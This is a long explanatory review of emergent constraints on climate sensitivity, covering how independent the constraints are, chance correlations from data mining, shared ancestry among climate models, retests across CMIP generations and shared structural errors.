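All four credible constraints implied a higher ECS than the average of the CMIP5 models. Only models with an ECS above 3.4 °C matched the observed D. One explanation is that many models err in the same direction. If their low clouds mix too little with the air above, or respond too weakly to warmer water, correcting the error raises the estimate, whichever aspect of the clouds researchers measure.

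The measurements behind this conclusion vary in quality. In Sherwood and colleagues' study, the observed S was near the middle of the models' range and the observed D was near the top, so the high estimate came mostly from D. But calculating D requires the speed at which air rises over whole ocean basins, which no instrument measures directly. The researchers took this speed from reanalyses and acknowledged that it may be poorly constrained.

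Statistical choices also raised some of the estimates. Schlund and colleagues recalculated the constraints for CMIP5 with the standard least-squares method. The best estimate fell from about 4 °C to 3.4 °C for LTMI, from 3.9 °C to 3.4 °C for Zhai's constraint, and from 4.0 °C to 3.7 °C for Brient and Schneider's. Part of the drop may be because least squares pulls estimates towards the models' average, and part may be because the set of models changed. Seven of the eleven constraints still gave a best estimate above the CMIP5 average of 3.3 °C.

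*Observational constraints on low cloud feedback reduce uncertainty of climate sensitivity* (2021) found a smaller feedback from marine low clouds than earlier studies had reported, and a more moderate ECS. It used observations of the clouds to constrain the feedback, so it did not depend on a correlation across models between one observable and ECS.

### Are the constraints independent?

Agreement among four constraints is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed. Constraints that all measure the same process share the same errors, while constraints that measure different processes each cover only part of ECS and need not agree.

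Caldwell and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of constraints across models. They found 64 statistically significant correlations, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Some correlation between constraints is inevitable, because researchers chose every observable for its correlation with ECS. But this cannot fully explain the result, because the constraints most strongly correlated with ECS were not noticeably more strongly correlated with one another than the rest were.

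All four credible constraints concern tropical low clouds. The constraints from Zhai and from Brient and Schneider share a mechanism and had a correlation of 0.5, so they are closer to two measurements of one thing than to two separate lines of evidence. D had weaker but significant correlations with both. The shallowness of low clouds was the least related to the others and had a correlation of −0.3 with D, although both concern the drying of the boundary layer by shallow convection. Caldwell and colleagues could not sort the full set into clear groups, partly because each correlation used a different set of models. They concluded that researchers need to understand how the constraints are related before they can properly combine them into a single estimate of ECS.

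Some constraints whose observables are closely correlated across models also give different estimates of real-world sensitivity. Zhai's cloud observable and the temperature swings used by Cox and colleagues had a correlation of 0.8 across 13 models, so they ranked the models in much the same order. Yet real measurements gave a sensitivity of 3.9 ± 0.45 °C with Zhai's constraint and a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C with Cox's. Either at least one of the measurements or fitted lines is wrong, or the real climate combines cloud behaviour and temperature swings in a way that is rare among the models.

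## How many strong correlations would a blind search find by chance?

Anyone who tries enough observables will find one that correlates strongly with ECS, even if the two have no physical connection. Several of the constraints above rest on a strong correlation with no clear mechanism, so it matters how often chance would produce such a correlation. Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues investigated this by automating the search in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining* (2014).

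### A search through 41,741 observables

The researchers correlated the ECS of 28 CMIP5 models with 41,741 features of the models' present-day climates, which they called fields. For each of 48 variables, they calculated the average, the year-to-year variability and the size of the seasonal cycle over a range of latitude bands, seasons and heights. An earlier search of CMIP3 models had covered 1,700 combinations of metrics and regions, but it was hard to establish which of the results were statistically significant.

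Caldwell and colleagues counted a correlation as strong if it was above 0.7 or below −0.7.

To estimate how many strong correlations would arise by chance, they replaced the 28 real ECS values with random numbers, counted the strong correlations and repeated this 1,000 times. Many of the fields are correlated with each other. Temperatures several kilometres up in the tropics, for example, are closely related to many other tropical fields. If ECS happens to correlate with one of these fields, it will correlate with many of the others too, so they left the fields unchanged to keep these relationships in the random trials.

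The real ECS values produced more strong correlations than 95% of the random trials. At face value, this meant that at least some of the fields were physically linked to ECS, but the trials gave every model an independent ECS, whereas some of the real models are closely related and have similar values.

### What chance produces with fewer independent models

The t-test described earlier gives the probability that an unrelated field reaches a correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction. Multiplying that probability by 41,741 gives the expected number of false hits. As an illustration, the table assumes that every field is unrelated to ECS.

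| Independent models | Chance that one field reaches 0.7 | False hits expected |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 or 2 |
| 24 | 14 in 100,000 | about 6 |
| 14 | 5 in 1,000 | about 200 |
| 8 | 5 in 100 | about 2,000 |

Suppose that 14 modelling centres each submit the same model twice under different names. A plot then has 28 points, but they lie on top of each other in pairs, so the correlation is the same as with 14. An unrelated field therefore still reaches a correlation of 0.7 by chance about 5 times in 1,000. A researcher who believes there are 28 independent models expects one or two false hits, finds around 200 and concludes that most of them are real.

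Williamson and colleagues demonstrate the effect of ensemble size more simply. They replaced each climate model with a random number generator that produced 100 unrelated output variables, which can be paired in 4,950 ways. Some pairs still correlated strongly, especially in small ensembles. By the same t-test, about 930 pairs would reach a correlation of 0.7 with five models, but usually none would with 30.

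Overlap between fields makes false hits cluster without changing their expected number. If the fields came in groups of 1,000 near-copies, most searches would find no strong correlations and a rare search would find 1,000 at once. The number of hits is therefore a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

### The corrected test

Caldwell and colleagues checked both kinds of overlap. They first removed redundant fields by repeatedly finding the most similar pair and discarding one of the two at random. This left fewer strong correlations, but still more than in 95% of random trials.

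They then did the same with the models. Removing independent models should increase the number of strong correlations, because a pattern is easier to match by chance with fewer points. But removing the first few models barely changed the number, which suggests those models added little information. The number did change in the random trials, because each near-copy there had its own ECS.

As a further check, they removed the eight most closely related models, then added copies of the remaining 20 to restore the original total. The copies did not change the number of strong correlations.

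The number stayed roughly constant until they had removed about four models, so they estimated that the ensemble contained about 24 independent ones. With 24 models, the real number of strong correlations was about equal to the 95th percentile of the random trials, so the apparent evidence for a physical link became borderline.

This estimate requires a judgement about which models count as related, so Caldwell and colleagues also designed a test that avoids it. If two models are nearly identical, their average contains almost all the information in the pair, so one can keep the average and drop the difference between them. They applied a general version of this to all 28 models, using a standard technique called empirical orthogonal functions to find combinations of models that are uncorrelated with one another. They called these combinations "meta-models". Each meta-model has its own value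 of ECS and of every field, all calculated by combining the original models' values in the same proportions.

They repeated the count with different numbers of meta-models, again using random values of ECS for comparison. The real number of strong correlations was below the 95th percentile of the random trials in every case. Chance could therefore explain all 41,741 relationships, however many independent models the ensemble contained.

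The result applies to the number of strong correlations, so some of them could still be real. The search is also poor at finding weaker real relationships. Even with 28 fully independent models, almost 300 unrelated fields would reach a correlation of 0.5 by chance, and a real correlation of that size would be lost among them. Focusing on the strongest correlations does not solve the problem, because a real one would mean that a single feature of today's climate controls much of future warming, which Caldwell and colleagues thought unlikely in such a complex system.

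### Why climate models are related

Modelling centres rarely write a new model from scratch. They often copy an existing one, from their own centre or another, and develop the copy under a new name. They also exchange whole components, such as the ocean or atmosphere, and adopt the same published parameterisations. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) points out that someone who sees only the names may assume the models are unrelated.

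Kuma and colleagues traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. They focused on the atmosphere, where most of the disagreement about ECS arises. Stanley (2023), in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, reports that the models belong to 12 main families and that models in the same family tend to give similar estimates of important climate properties.

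The American model CESM1 shows how one family can spread through an ensemble. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* started with 37 CMIP5 models and removed close relatives so that the rest could reasonably count as separate. CESM1 stayed, but five others went:

- CCSM4, its predecessor from the same centre
- two versions of NorESM1, a closely related Norwegian model
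- BNU-ESM and FIO-ESM, two Chinese models that use older, coarser versions of its atmosphere

This sharing continued in CMIP6. *ClimateSet* (2023), a collection of climate model output for machine learning, notes that the Australian model ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric model as Britain's HadGEM3. Some centres also submit the same model at several resolutions or with different optional components.

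The relationships also appear in the models' output. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by the similarity of their simulated temperature or rainfall. The groups matched many of the known relationships, including those between models that share an atmospheric component and between successive versions of one model.

Estimates of the number of independent models vary a lot. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, examined how well 24 models simulated the 20th-century climate. Kuma and colleagues report the study's estimate as about 8 independent models. Pennell and Reichler also found similarities among all the models, not just those from the same centre.

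An estimate of 8 out of 24 is much lower than Caldwell's 24 out of 28. The two studies used different ensembles. Pennell and Reichler looked for shared patterns in how the models simulate the climate, while Caldwell and colleagues asked how many models they could remove before the number of strong correlations changed. Models that share some code but are not near-copies could count as independent by Caldwell's measure but not by Pennell and Reichler's. The meta-model test avoids having to choose between the two measures.

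The models in an AI ensemble can overlap too. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) found that sixteen models provided about as much independent opinion as fewer than two independent ones would.

Choosing one model per centre, as Cox and colleagues did for their constraint on temperature swings, only partly solves the problem. Critics object that models from one centre can differ substantially, and Kuma and colleagues note that the rule keeps models from different centres that share code.

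Similar output is also an imperfect sign of shared ancestry, since two independent models may agree because both are right. So Kuma and colleagues used the models' documented history instead. When they gave less weight to models with many relatives, the difference in average ECS between CMIP5 and CMIP6 shrank.

### The search that nobody counts

Caldwell and colleagues could correct for the size of their search because they knew how many fields they had tried. Most constraints come from a search spread across many research groups, each of which tries a few observables on the same public archive and publishes those that work. No one knows how many observables the groups try in total.

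Suppose 50 groups each test 10 observables, none of which has a connection to ECS, on 28 independent models. At the usual 5% significance level, about 25 of the 500 tests will appear to succeed. Each group has about a 40% chance of at least one success, so around 20 groups will have something to publish. Readers would see about 20 papers, each reporting a significant correlation after only 10 tests, and would not see the roughly 475 tests that failed.

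The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 28 models, a correlation of about 0.37 is significant at the 5% level for one test, but the threshold rises to about 0.67 for 500 tests. Lipat's correlation of −0.48 between the Hadley circulation's edge and ECS would pass the single test but not the corrected one. It came from only 21 models, so its threshold would be higher still. But the right correction depends on the number of tests, which nobody recorded.

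Nowack and Watson-Parris, in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, compare the continuing search for constraints to this kind of multiple testing. Scientists who search for long enough will find some strong correlations. Focusing on the strongest makes the problem worse, because chance is most likely to have inflated those.

A single group can run many tests without noticing. Williamson and colleagues warn about "p-hacking", in which researchers adjust their choices until a result becomes significant. For rainfall, a researcher could choose any timescale from short downpours to decades, and each choice gives a different X and Y. Someone who tries several timescales and reports the best one has run several tests, even if the paper describes only one. Fasullo and Trenberth found their two humidity zones through a similar search across a map, and the relationship did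 not hold in CMIP5, as Caldwell and colleagues point out.

Williamson and colleagues mention a proposal for dealing with this overconfidence, which is to increase the scatter around the fitted line by a chosen factor. For a correlation of 0.7, multiplying the unexplained variance by 1.5 reduces the largest possible narrowing of the range from 29% to about 13%. The factor is a matter of judgement because it is meant to account for failed attempts, and their number is unknown.

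### Why the order of mechanism and correlation matters

If researchers propose a mechanism before they search, they know which observable to test and whether the correlation should be positive or negative. They run only one test, so the ordinary 5% threshold gives a 5% chance of a false positive. Caldwell and colleagues accept a simple t-test in this case. If researchers find the correlation first, they have already had thousands of chances to find one by luck, and adding an explanation afterwards does not correct for that.

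The objection to explaining a correlation after finding it is that explanations are too easy to come up with. The parts of the climate system are so closely connected that someone can usually suggest a plausible link between any two of them, including two that correlate by chance. Nowack and Watson-Parris expect that physical mechanisms will at least partly explain some of the correlations from a long search, and that others will be pure coincidence. A plausible explanation does little to show which kind a correlation is.

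Suppose a blind search finds 20 strong correlations, of which 2 are real and 18 arose by chance. If researchers can find a plausible explanation for both real ones and for two thirds of the others, 14 correlations remain. Requiring an explanation has then raised the share of real relationships only from one in ten to one in seven.

Now suppose that physical theory suggests 20 observables before anyone looks at the data, and that only 5 of these suggestions are right. If all 5 pass the significance test and 5% of the other 15 pass by chance, there will be fewer than one false hit on average, so most of the relationships that pass will be real. If theory is right less often, a smaller share of the hits will be real, but the number of false hits will stay small.

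Mann and Schmidt (2014) apply this distinction in *A Bit More Sensitive*, a commentary on the mixing constraint from Sherwood and colleagues. They mention a talk in which Caldwell warned that searching for correlations with ECS would give many false positives. In their view, Sherwood and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing physical processes with a prior connection to sensitivity and by not claiming overly precise probabilities.

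This defence is only partly convincing. The idea that mixing dries out low clouds limited which observables Sherwood and colleagues could reasonably test, but it did not determine every detail, such as which oceans to leave out when measuring D.

Readers also can't easily tell whether the mechanism or the correlation came first, because a paper usually presents the mechanism first whatever the order of discovery. Researchers who have worked with an ensemble for years may already know roughly which of its features go with high sensitivity, and this can influence which mechanisms they think of.

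A mechanism proposed after a correlation is found can still become good evidence if it correctly predicts something the researchers have not yet checked. The credibility criteria from the snow work include this kind of test. For older constraints without a clear explanation, Caldwell and colleagues considered it necessary but not sufficient that the relationship also hold in other ensembles.

### What data mining is good for

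Caldwell and colleagues still published a list of the strongest correlations as a starting point for finding real relationships. They reported that the best predictors were related to the Southern Ocean. Researchers can then use physical reasoning to support or reject each candidate.

Williamson and colleagues defend data mining for a similar reason. Distant parts of the climate can be linked in ways that no one would guess. For example, the tropical Pacific warming known as El Niño shifts the odds of particular weather in many land regions over the following months. Researchers have found other long-distance links by searching for correlations and working out the physics afterwards. A search restricted to mechanisms scientists have already thought of could miss constraints based on such links.

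An independent test of a candidate has to use models that were not part of the search. An unrelated field that reached a correlation of 0.7 by chance in CMIP5 will reach 0.7 every time someone repeats the calculation on the same models.

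## Did the published constraints hold when new models arrived?

Most published constraints did not hold. Each CMIP generation includes models that were not used to find the earlier constraints, so researchers can check whether the correlations persist in the new models. Four of five older constraints lost their correlation between CMIP3 and CMIP5. Most of the eleven retested on CMIP6 weakened, and several nearly disappeared. The test is also lenient, because many new models are revised versions of old ones.

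### From CMIP3 to CMIP5

Caldwell and colleagues retested five constraints that predated CMIP5: Volodin's cloud difference, the energy balance of the Southern Hemisphere, Fasullo and Trenberth's two humidity zones, and the size of the seasonal swing in surface temperature, which Covey and colleagues had proposed in 2000 using CMIP1 models. The table gives each observable's correlation with ECS. Values in the CMIP3 column can differ from the published ones because Caldwell and colleagues could use only models with enough output to split ECS into feedbacks.

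| Observable | As first published | CMIP3 | CMIP5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud difference between latitudes (Volodin) | −0.82 | −0.42 | −0.60 |
| Southern Hemisphere energy balance | −0.73 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Humidity, dry zone (Fasullo and Trenberth) | −0.81 | −0.78 | −0.26 |
| Humidity, moist zone (Fasullo and Trenberth) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Seasonal temperature swing (Covey) | 0.40 | −0.36 | 0.35 |

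The constraints based on humidity zones weakened the most. In CMIP3 they could have narrowed the range of ECS by up to 37% and 33%, but in CMIP5 by only 3% and 1%. Fasullo and Trenberth found the zones on a map of correlations by latitude and height. The supplement to their paper includes the same map for CMIP5, where the moist zone's correlation is gone and the dry zone's is weaker and closer to the surface.

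The two maps still look broadly alike. There may be a real link between tropical humidity and ECS, but a box drawn around the strongest correlations in one ensemble includes the places where chance strengthened the correlation most. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that the failed constraints may have been "over-tuned to their training dataset", since several of them correlate well with newer constraints that did work in CMIP5.

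The correlation for the seasonal swing changed sign twice in three generations of models. Caldwell and colleagues did not treat this as conclusive, because they had expected only a weak relationship and had few models to detect it with.

Volodin's constraint held, and its correlation could narrow the range of climate sensitivity by up to 20%. The correlation was weaker in the 12 CMIP3 models that Caldwell and colleagues could use than in the 27 CMIP5 models, even though Volodin had discovered the constraint in CMIP3. With so few models, the choice of which to include can affect the correlation as much as the change of generation does.

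### Eleven constraints in CMIP6

Schlund and colleagues ran the larger test, with 28 CMIP5 models and 42 CMIP6 models. They chose the eleven constraints because their evaluation software already included them. For each constraint they used every model with the necessary output, so even their CMIP5 results can differ from those in the original papers.

In the table, p is the probability that an observable unrelated to ECS would reach a correlation at least that strong by chance. The ECS columns give the best estimate and the 66% range. The second constraint from Tian compares models' humidity errors north and south of the equator over the tropical Pacific.

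| Constraint | r², CMIP5 → CMIP6 | p, CMIP5 → CMIP6 | ECS using CMIP5 (°C) | ECS using CMIP6 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cloud reflection (Brient and Schneider) | 0.38 → 0.12 | 0.0005 → 0.036 | 3.72 ± 0.59 | 4.32 ± 1.07 |
| Mixing index, LTMI (Sherwood) | 0.41 → 0.16 | 0.0002 → 0.014 | 3.42 ± 0.65 | 3.67 ± 1.06 |
| Cloud difference between latitudes (Volodin) | 0.38 → 0.18 | 0.0004 → 0.006 | 3.74 ± 0.64 | 4.21 ± 1.04 |
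| Small-scale mixing, S (Sherwood) | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.065 → 0.040 | 3.07 ± 0.73 | 3.48 ± 1.07 |
| Seasonal low-cloud cover (Zhai) | 0.05 → 0.62 | 0.26 → below 0.0001 | 3.35 ± 0.74 | 3.79 ± 0.67 |
| Large-scale mixing, D (Sherwood) | 0.28 → 0.03 | 0.004 → 0.28 | 3.65 ± 0.64 | 3.77 ± 1.06 |
| Temperature swings (Cox) | 0.31 → 0.01 | 0.003 → 0.54 | 3.03 ± 0.73 | 3.71 ± 1.09 |
| Hadley circulation edge (Lipat) | 0.18 → below 0.01 | 0.023 → 0.68 | 2.97 ± 0.75 | 3.75 ± 1.11 |
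| Southern rain belt (Tian) | 0.33 → below 0.01 | 0.001 → 0.82 | 3.87 ± 0.67 | 3.84 ± 1.09 |
| Pacific humidity difference (Tian) | 0.24 → 0.06 | 0.009 → 0.13 | 3.88 ± 0.75 | 4.15 ± 1.10 |
| Humidity profile (Su) | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 3.30 ± 0.88 | 3.77 ± 1.35 |

Nine of the eleven relationships were less significant in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. Eight had a p-value below 0.05 in CMIP5 and five did in CMIP6, but only three did in both: low-cloud reflection, LTMI and Volodin's cloud difference. Volodin found his constraint using only CMIP3 models, so it has now passed this test on two newer sets of models. None of the other ten has as good a record, but his explanation for the constraint is one of the least convincing.

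Small-scale mixing passed the significance test in CMIP6 although its r² did not rise, because more models were available and a correlation of the same size is more significant in a larger ensemble. The failure of Su's humidity profile is worse than its p-values indicate, because the line sloped upwards in CMIP5, as expected, but downwards in CMIP6.

If none of the eleven observables were related to ECS, about one in twenty would pass by chance, so five passes suggest that some real skill remains. This evidence is weakened because the models share code and the constraints overlap.

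The earlier credibility verdicts from Caldwell and colleagues matched these results only in part. Schlund and colleagues retested three constraints that Caldwell and colleagues had judged credible. Low-cloud reflection and seasonal low-cloud cover passed in CMIP6, but large-scale mixing failed. S and LTMI, which Caldwell and colleagues had rejected, both passed. Of the five they had called unclear or uncertain, only Volodin's passed. A vague mechanism was therefore a reasonable warning sign, though constraints with specific mechanisms could also fail.

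### The ECS estimates followed the models

The constrained ranges were on average 51% wider in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. Much of this increase came from a wider spread in the models' own ECS values. The values that Schlund and colleagues list have a 66% range of about ±0.7 °C in CMIP5 and ±1.0 °C in CMIP6, an increase of nearly half. In CMIP6, ten of the eleven constraints gave a range at least as wide as the models' own. Even in CMIP5, only five constraints gave a narrower range than the models' own, by 16% at most.

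The constraints' best estimates of ECS rose by 12% on average from CMIP5 to CMIP6, while the models' average ECS rose by 15%, from 3.3 to 3.8 °C. The Cox and Lipat constraints and Tian's rain-belt constraint all gave between 3.7 and 3.9 °C in CMIP6, because their correlations with ECS were close to zero and least squares then returns roughly the models' average. The Cox estimate, which is based on temperature swings, rose from 3.0 to 3.7 °C even though the observed temperature record was the same.

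If an observable governed ECS, a generation of models with higher sensitivity should have a different average value of the observable, and the averages should move along the line fitted to the older models. Schlund and colleagues found that the averages moved off that line. The temperature-swing metric Ψ, for example, averaged about 0.16 °C in both generations while average ECS rose by half a degree, so something else had raised the newer models' sensitivity.

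### The exception: seasonal low-cloud cover

Zhai's constraint was the only one whose r² increased, from 0.05 in CMIP5 to 0.62 in CMIP6. The low CMIP5 value depended on the choice of models. Schlund and colleagues found an r² of 0.38 with 15 of the CMIP5 models that Zhai and colleagues had used, and adding 11 others reduced it to 0.05.

The CMIP6 result calls for similar caution, because only 26 of the 42 models had the necessary output. The missing 16 include both the most sensitive model (CanESM5, at 5.6 °C) and the least sensitive (INM-CM4-8, at 1.8 °C). Three of the 26 are versions of one American model, CESM2, and have high ECS and nearly the same cloud response, so they strengthen the correlation without adding three independent pieces of evidence.

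Schlund and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it. One possible explanation is that Zhai's regions pick up some of the change in clouds outside the tropics that raised sensitivity in CMIP6. Those regions extend to 40° latitude, further from the equator than the regions in most of the other low-cloud constraints.

### Chance, too few models or new physics?

Schlund and colleagues offer several explanations for the weaker relationships. Some of the original correlations may have arisen by chance, and others may have depended on a small or unusual set of models, as Zhai's did. The physics that makes models differ from one another may also have changed.

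The last explanation comes from Zelinka and colleagues, who attributed much of the higher sensitivity in CMIP6 to low clouds outside the tropics, especially over the Southern Ocean. Clouds there contain a mixture of ice and supercooled water, which stays liquid below 0 °C. As the air warms, liquid replaces some of the ice. Liquid clouds are brighter and last longer, so they reflect more sunlight and slow the warming. Many CMIP6 models start with more liquid and less ice in these clouds, so the clouds brighten less as the planet warms and ECS is higher.

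In CMIP3 and CMIP5, most of the spread in cloud feedback among models came from the subtropical regions where air sinks. Most published constraints are based on some property of those regions, so they can't be used to distinguish models that differ mainly over the Southern Ocean.

An informal test on a climate researcher's blog, *Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?* (2020), fits this account. It divided the globe into boxes 5° wide, measured how strongly clouds in each box responded to local temperature, and correlated that response with ECS. Across 18 CMIP5 models, the strongest correlations were at the edges of the subtropical cloud regions, especially near Hawaii. In CMIP6, almost all of these correlations disappeared, with only hints remaining over the Southern Ocean.

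The post suggests that CMIP6 may contain three kinds of model: those with low sensitivity, those with high sensitivity from subtropical clouds, and those with high sensitivity from Southern Ocean clouds. An observable from either region would then identify only one of the two high-sensitivity groups. The author calls the calculation quick and did not test the three-way split.

The variance of ECS was about 2.2 times as large in CMIP6 as in CMIP5. If new physics only added scatter to otherwise sound relationships, and the slope of the line and the variance of X stayed the same, r² should have fallen to about 46% of its old value. The table compares this rough prediction with the result.

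| Constraint | r² in CMIP5 | Predicted for CMIP6 | Found in CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud difference between latitudes (Volodin) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Mixing index, LTMI (Sherwood) | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Low-cloud reflection (Brient and Schneider) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Large-scale mixing, D (Sherwood) | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Temperature swings (Cox) | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Southern rain belt (Tian) | 0.33 | 0.15 | below 0.01 |

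Extra scatter could account for most of the decline in the first three, but the others fell further. With about 40 models, a correlation can easily be off by 0.15 by chance. The shortfall for D is only slightly larger than that, while those for temperature swings and the rain belt are about twice as large. For temperature swings, researchers later traced the problem to a quantity that the theory assumed was unrelated to ECS. For the rain belt, these results don't show whether the CMIP5 correlation arose by chance or reflected a real link that newer models no longer have.

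Schlund and colleagues add that simpler models may have made the older constraints look stronger than they were. If the CMIP5 models lacked a process that matters in the real climate, they would have agreed too closely on the relationship between X and ECS. On this view, the weaker relationships in CMIP6 are more realistic, and the CMIP5 ranges were too narrow.

Some of these explanations imply different results for the CMIP7 models. A correlation that arose by chance should stay near zero, while one that Southern Ocean clouds had obscured should return if the models simulate those clouds more similarly. The test will be clearest if researchers choose the regions, observables and expected signs before they see the new output.

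### Sound for a feedback, useless for ECS

A constraint can correctly predict one feedback and still be a poor predictor of ECS, because ECS also depends on the other feedbacks. Suppose an observable has a correlation of 0.8 with the contribution of subtropical clouds to ECS in both CMIP5 and CMIP6. Suppose also that this contribution has a standard deviation of 0.65 °C in both, and that neither it nor the observable is correlated with the rest of ECS. With the CMIP5 spread of 0.74 °C, the observable's correlation with ECS would be 0.8 × 0.65 / 0.74 = 0.70. With the CMIP6 spread of 1.08 °C, it would be 0.48. The r² with ECS would fall by about half, even though the constraint predicted the contribution of subtropical clouds equally well in both generations.

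Caldwell and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kamae and colleagues that used an ensemble of model versions with different parameters and cloud rules. In that ensemble, LTMI predicted low-cloud feedback but not ECS.

Schlund and colleagues conclude that constraints based on a process are best read as constraints on that process. This is plausible, but their study correlated each observable only with ECS. To show that a failed constraint still works for its own feedback, researchers would have to test it against that feedback. The snow constraint has passed such a test in both CMIP5 and CMIP6, but its success does not carry over to clouds.

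The narrower claim is also less useful, because a constraint on subtropical clouds can reduce only the part of the uncertainty in ECS that those clouds cause, and that part was a smaller share of the total in CMIP6 than before.

### Constraints on winds and rainfall

Constraints on regional climate had a mixed record too. Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Constraints on the Large-Scale Atmospheric Circulation and Regional Hydroclimate*, retested three of them in CMIP6. To check how independent CMIP6 was of the previous generation, they paired 22 of its models with their direct predecessors. The jet shifts and wind changes projected by the new models did not correlate significantly with those projected by their predecessors, so CMIP6 was at least a partial out-of-sample test.

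The most successful constraint concerned the Southern Hemisphere jet stream, a belt of strong westerly winds that moves towards the pole in model projections. Models whose winter jet starts too close to the equator project a larger shift. This relationship first appeared in CMIP3 and held in the next two generations, although it explained about 61% of the variance between models in CMIP5 and only 25% in CMIP6.

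Simpson and colleagues also used the line fitted to CMIP5 to predict the shift in each CMIP6 model, which is a stricter test than fitting a new line. The CMIP5 line explained 32% of the variance. The real jet lies near the poleward end of the models' range, so the constraint implies a shift of less than 0.5° of latitude under high emissions by late this century, compared with a model average of 1.8°. The 95% range is wide, from about 3° towards the pole to 2° towards the equator.

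As with Volodin's constraint, nobody has a satisfactory explanation for the jet relationship. An earlier explanation linked it to how long the jet's wobbles last, but models differ in how long they last mainly in summer, whereas the relationship is strongest in winter.

The second constraint had a well-tested mechanism. Stationary waves are large bends in the winter westerlies that stay in roughly the same place. As the planet warms, winds high over the subtropics strengthen and the bends lengthen, which changes the north–south winds over North America. Models with larger waves today show a larger change in these winds. The slope of this relationship was similar in CMIP5 and CMIP6, but the share of variance the relationship explained fell from about 30% to 9–15%.

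The models that exaggerated the waves most in CMIP5 had more realistic successors, so the models' values of X were closer together and a measurement could exclude fewer of them. Unlike the averages for ECS, the average forecast also moved along the fitted line in the direction the CMIP5 constraint had implied. The wave constraint would count as weakened by the measures in the table of ECS constraints, even though it had correctly predicted how better models would change.

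Its extension to rainfall was less secure. In CMIP5, models with larger waves also projected more winter rain on the US west coast, but that correlation was not significant without six models that had very large errors, and it was largely absent in CMIP6.

The third constraint related future rainfall in California to how strongly El Niño affects the state's rain today. Its original version measured this link in simulations of 2006 to 2099, so it could not be compared with observations. When Simpson and colleagues used 1948 to 2014 instead, the correlation with future rainfall was not significant in either generation of models. The observed correlation between El Niño and California rain was also too uncertain to help. It is 0.30 to 0.35, depending on the dataset, but with fewer than 70 winters of data its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.51, which covers a large part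 of the models' range.

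## What if all the models share the same error?

A relationship between X and Y can pass every significance test, hold in each new generation of models and still be wrong about the Earth. This can happen if all the models simplify a process in the same way and the relationship depends on that simplification. Comparing the models with each other will not reveal the problem, because they all share it.

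A structural error is a mistake or omission in the form of a model's equations, so adjusting the model's constants cannot remove it. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, argue that a shared structural error can make a correlation stronger as well as misleading. Suppose the models in an ensemble differ in only one constant. X and Y then vary only with that constant, so the points fall on a single curve, however badly the models represent the Earth. If the models also differed in constants that affect Y but not X, the points would scatter. A very tight relationship may therefore mean that the models are too simple or too alike.

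### A worked example with and without a deep ocean

Sanderson and colleagues demonstrated this with two simple climate models, making 50 versions of each by varying the constants. The first is the one-box model behind the temperature-swing constraint, which treats the ocean as a single layer. The second adds a deep ocean with heat capacity C₀ and temperature T₀:

C dT/dt = F − λT − εγ(T − T₀)

C₀ dT₀/dt = γ(T − T₀)

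As before, C is the heat capacity of the upper layer, and γ measures how easily heat passes into the deep ocean. The factor ε adjusts how strongly this heat loss affects the surface. In every run, the forcing F rose by 0.05 W/m² a year for 140 years, roughly the forcing from carbon dioxide rising 1% a year until it quadruples. F then stayed constant for another 140 years, with random noise throughout.

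In both ensembles, warming by year 70 predicted warming by year 140 well, but it predicted warming by year 280 well only in the one-layer ensemble. The table shows why, using three models with constants within the ranges that Sanderson and colleagues used. For simplicity, ε is 1 and there is no noise.

| Model | Warming by year 70 (°C) | Year 140 | Year 280 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (λ = 1.8, C = 15) | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
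| Two layers (λ = 1.5, γ = 0.5, C = 8, C₀ = 100) | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Two layers (λ = 0.8, γ = 1.3, C = 8, C₀ = 300) | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 8.8 |

The three models are almost indistinguishable for 140 years. In the third, weak feedback damping allows a lot of eventual warming, but rapid heat uptake by the deep ocean masks this warming. Once the forcing stops rising, the surface layer soon catches up, and the remaining warming depends on the deep ocean.

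Suppose the real world behaved like the last model, but researchers had only one-layer models. Every one-layer model in the ensemble's range that warms 1.7 °C by year 70 warms 3.7 to 4.1 °C by year 280. The constraint would look precise, but the true value would be 4.9 °C.

Suppose the researchers could measure λ instead and found its true value, 0.8. The one-layer models would then predict about 8.7 °C by year 280, nearly 4 °C too high. Both constraints would have a strong correlation and a sound physical argument, yet they would contradict each other and both be wrong.

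Sanderson and colleagues regard disagreement between statistically robust constraints as a rare quantitative sign of structural error. The cloud-based and temperature-swing constraints on ECS disagree in a similar way. Sanderson and colleagues also tested a version of the temperature-swing metric Ψ, which strongly predicted later warming in the one-layer ensemble but had little or no correlation with warming by year 280 in the two-layer ensemble.

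The example shows how a shared error could produce a convincing constraint. It does not show that any published constraint has this flaw, because all current CMIP models have a deep ocean.

### Evidence from varying one model

Climate scientists have seen the same problem in ensembles made by varying the constants of a single full climate model. All the versions share one structure, so researchers can test the relationships they find against models from other centres. Sanderson and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Piani and colleagues, which found patterns correlated with ECS in an ensemble of this kind so large that chance was an unlikely explanation. Yet the relationships gave inaccurate values of ECS for the CMIP models.

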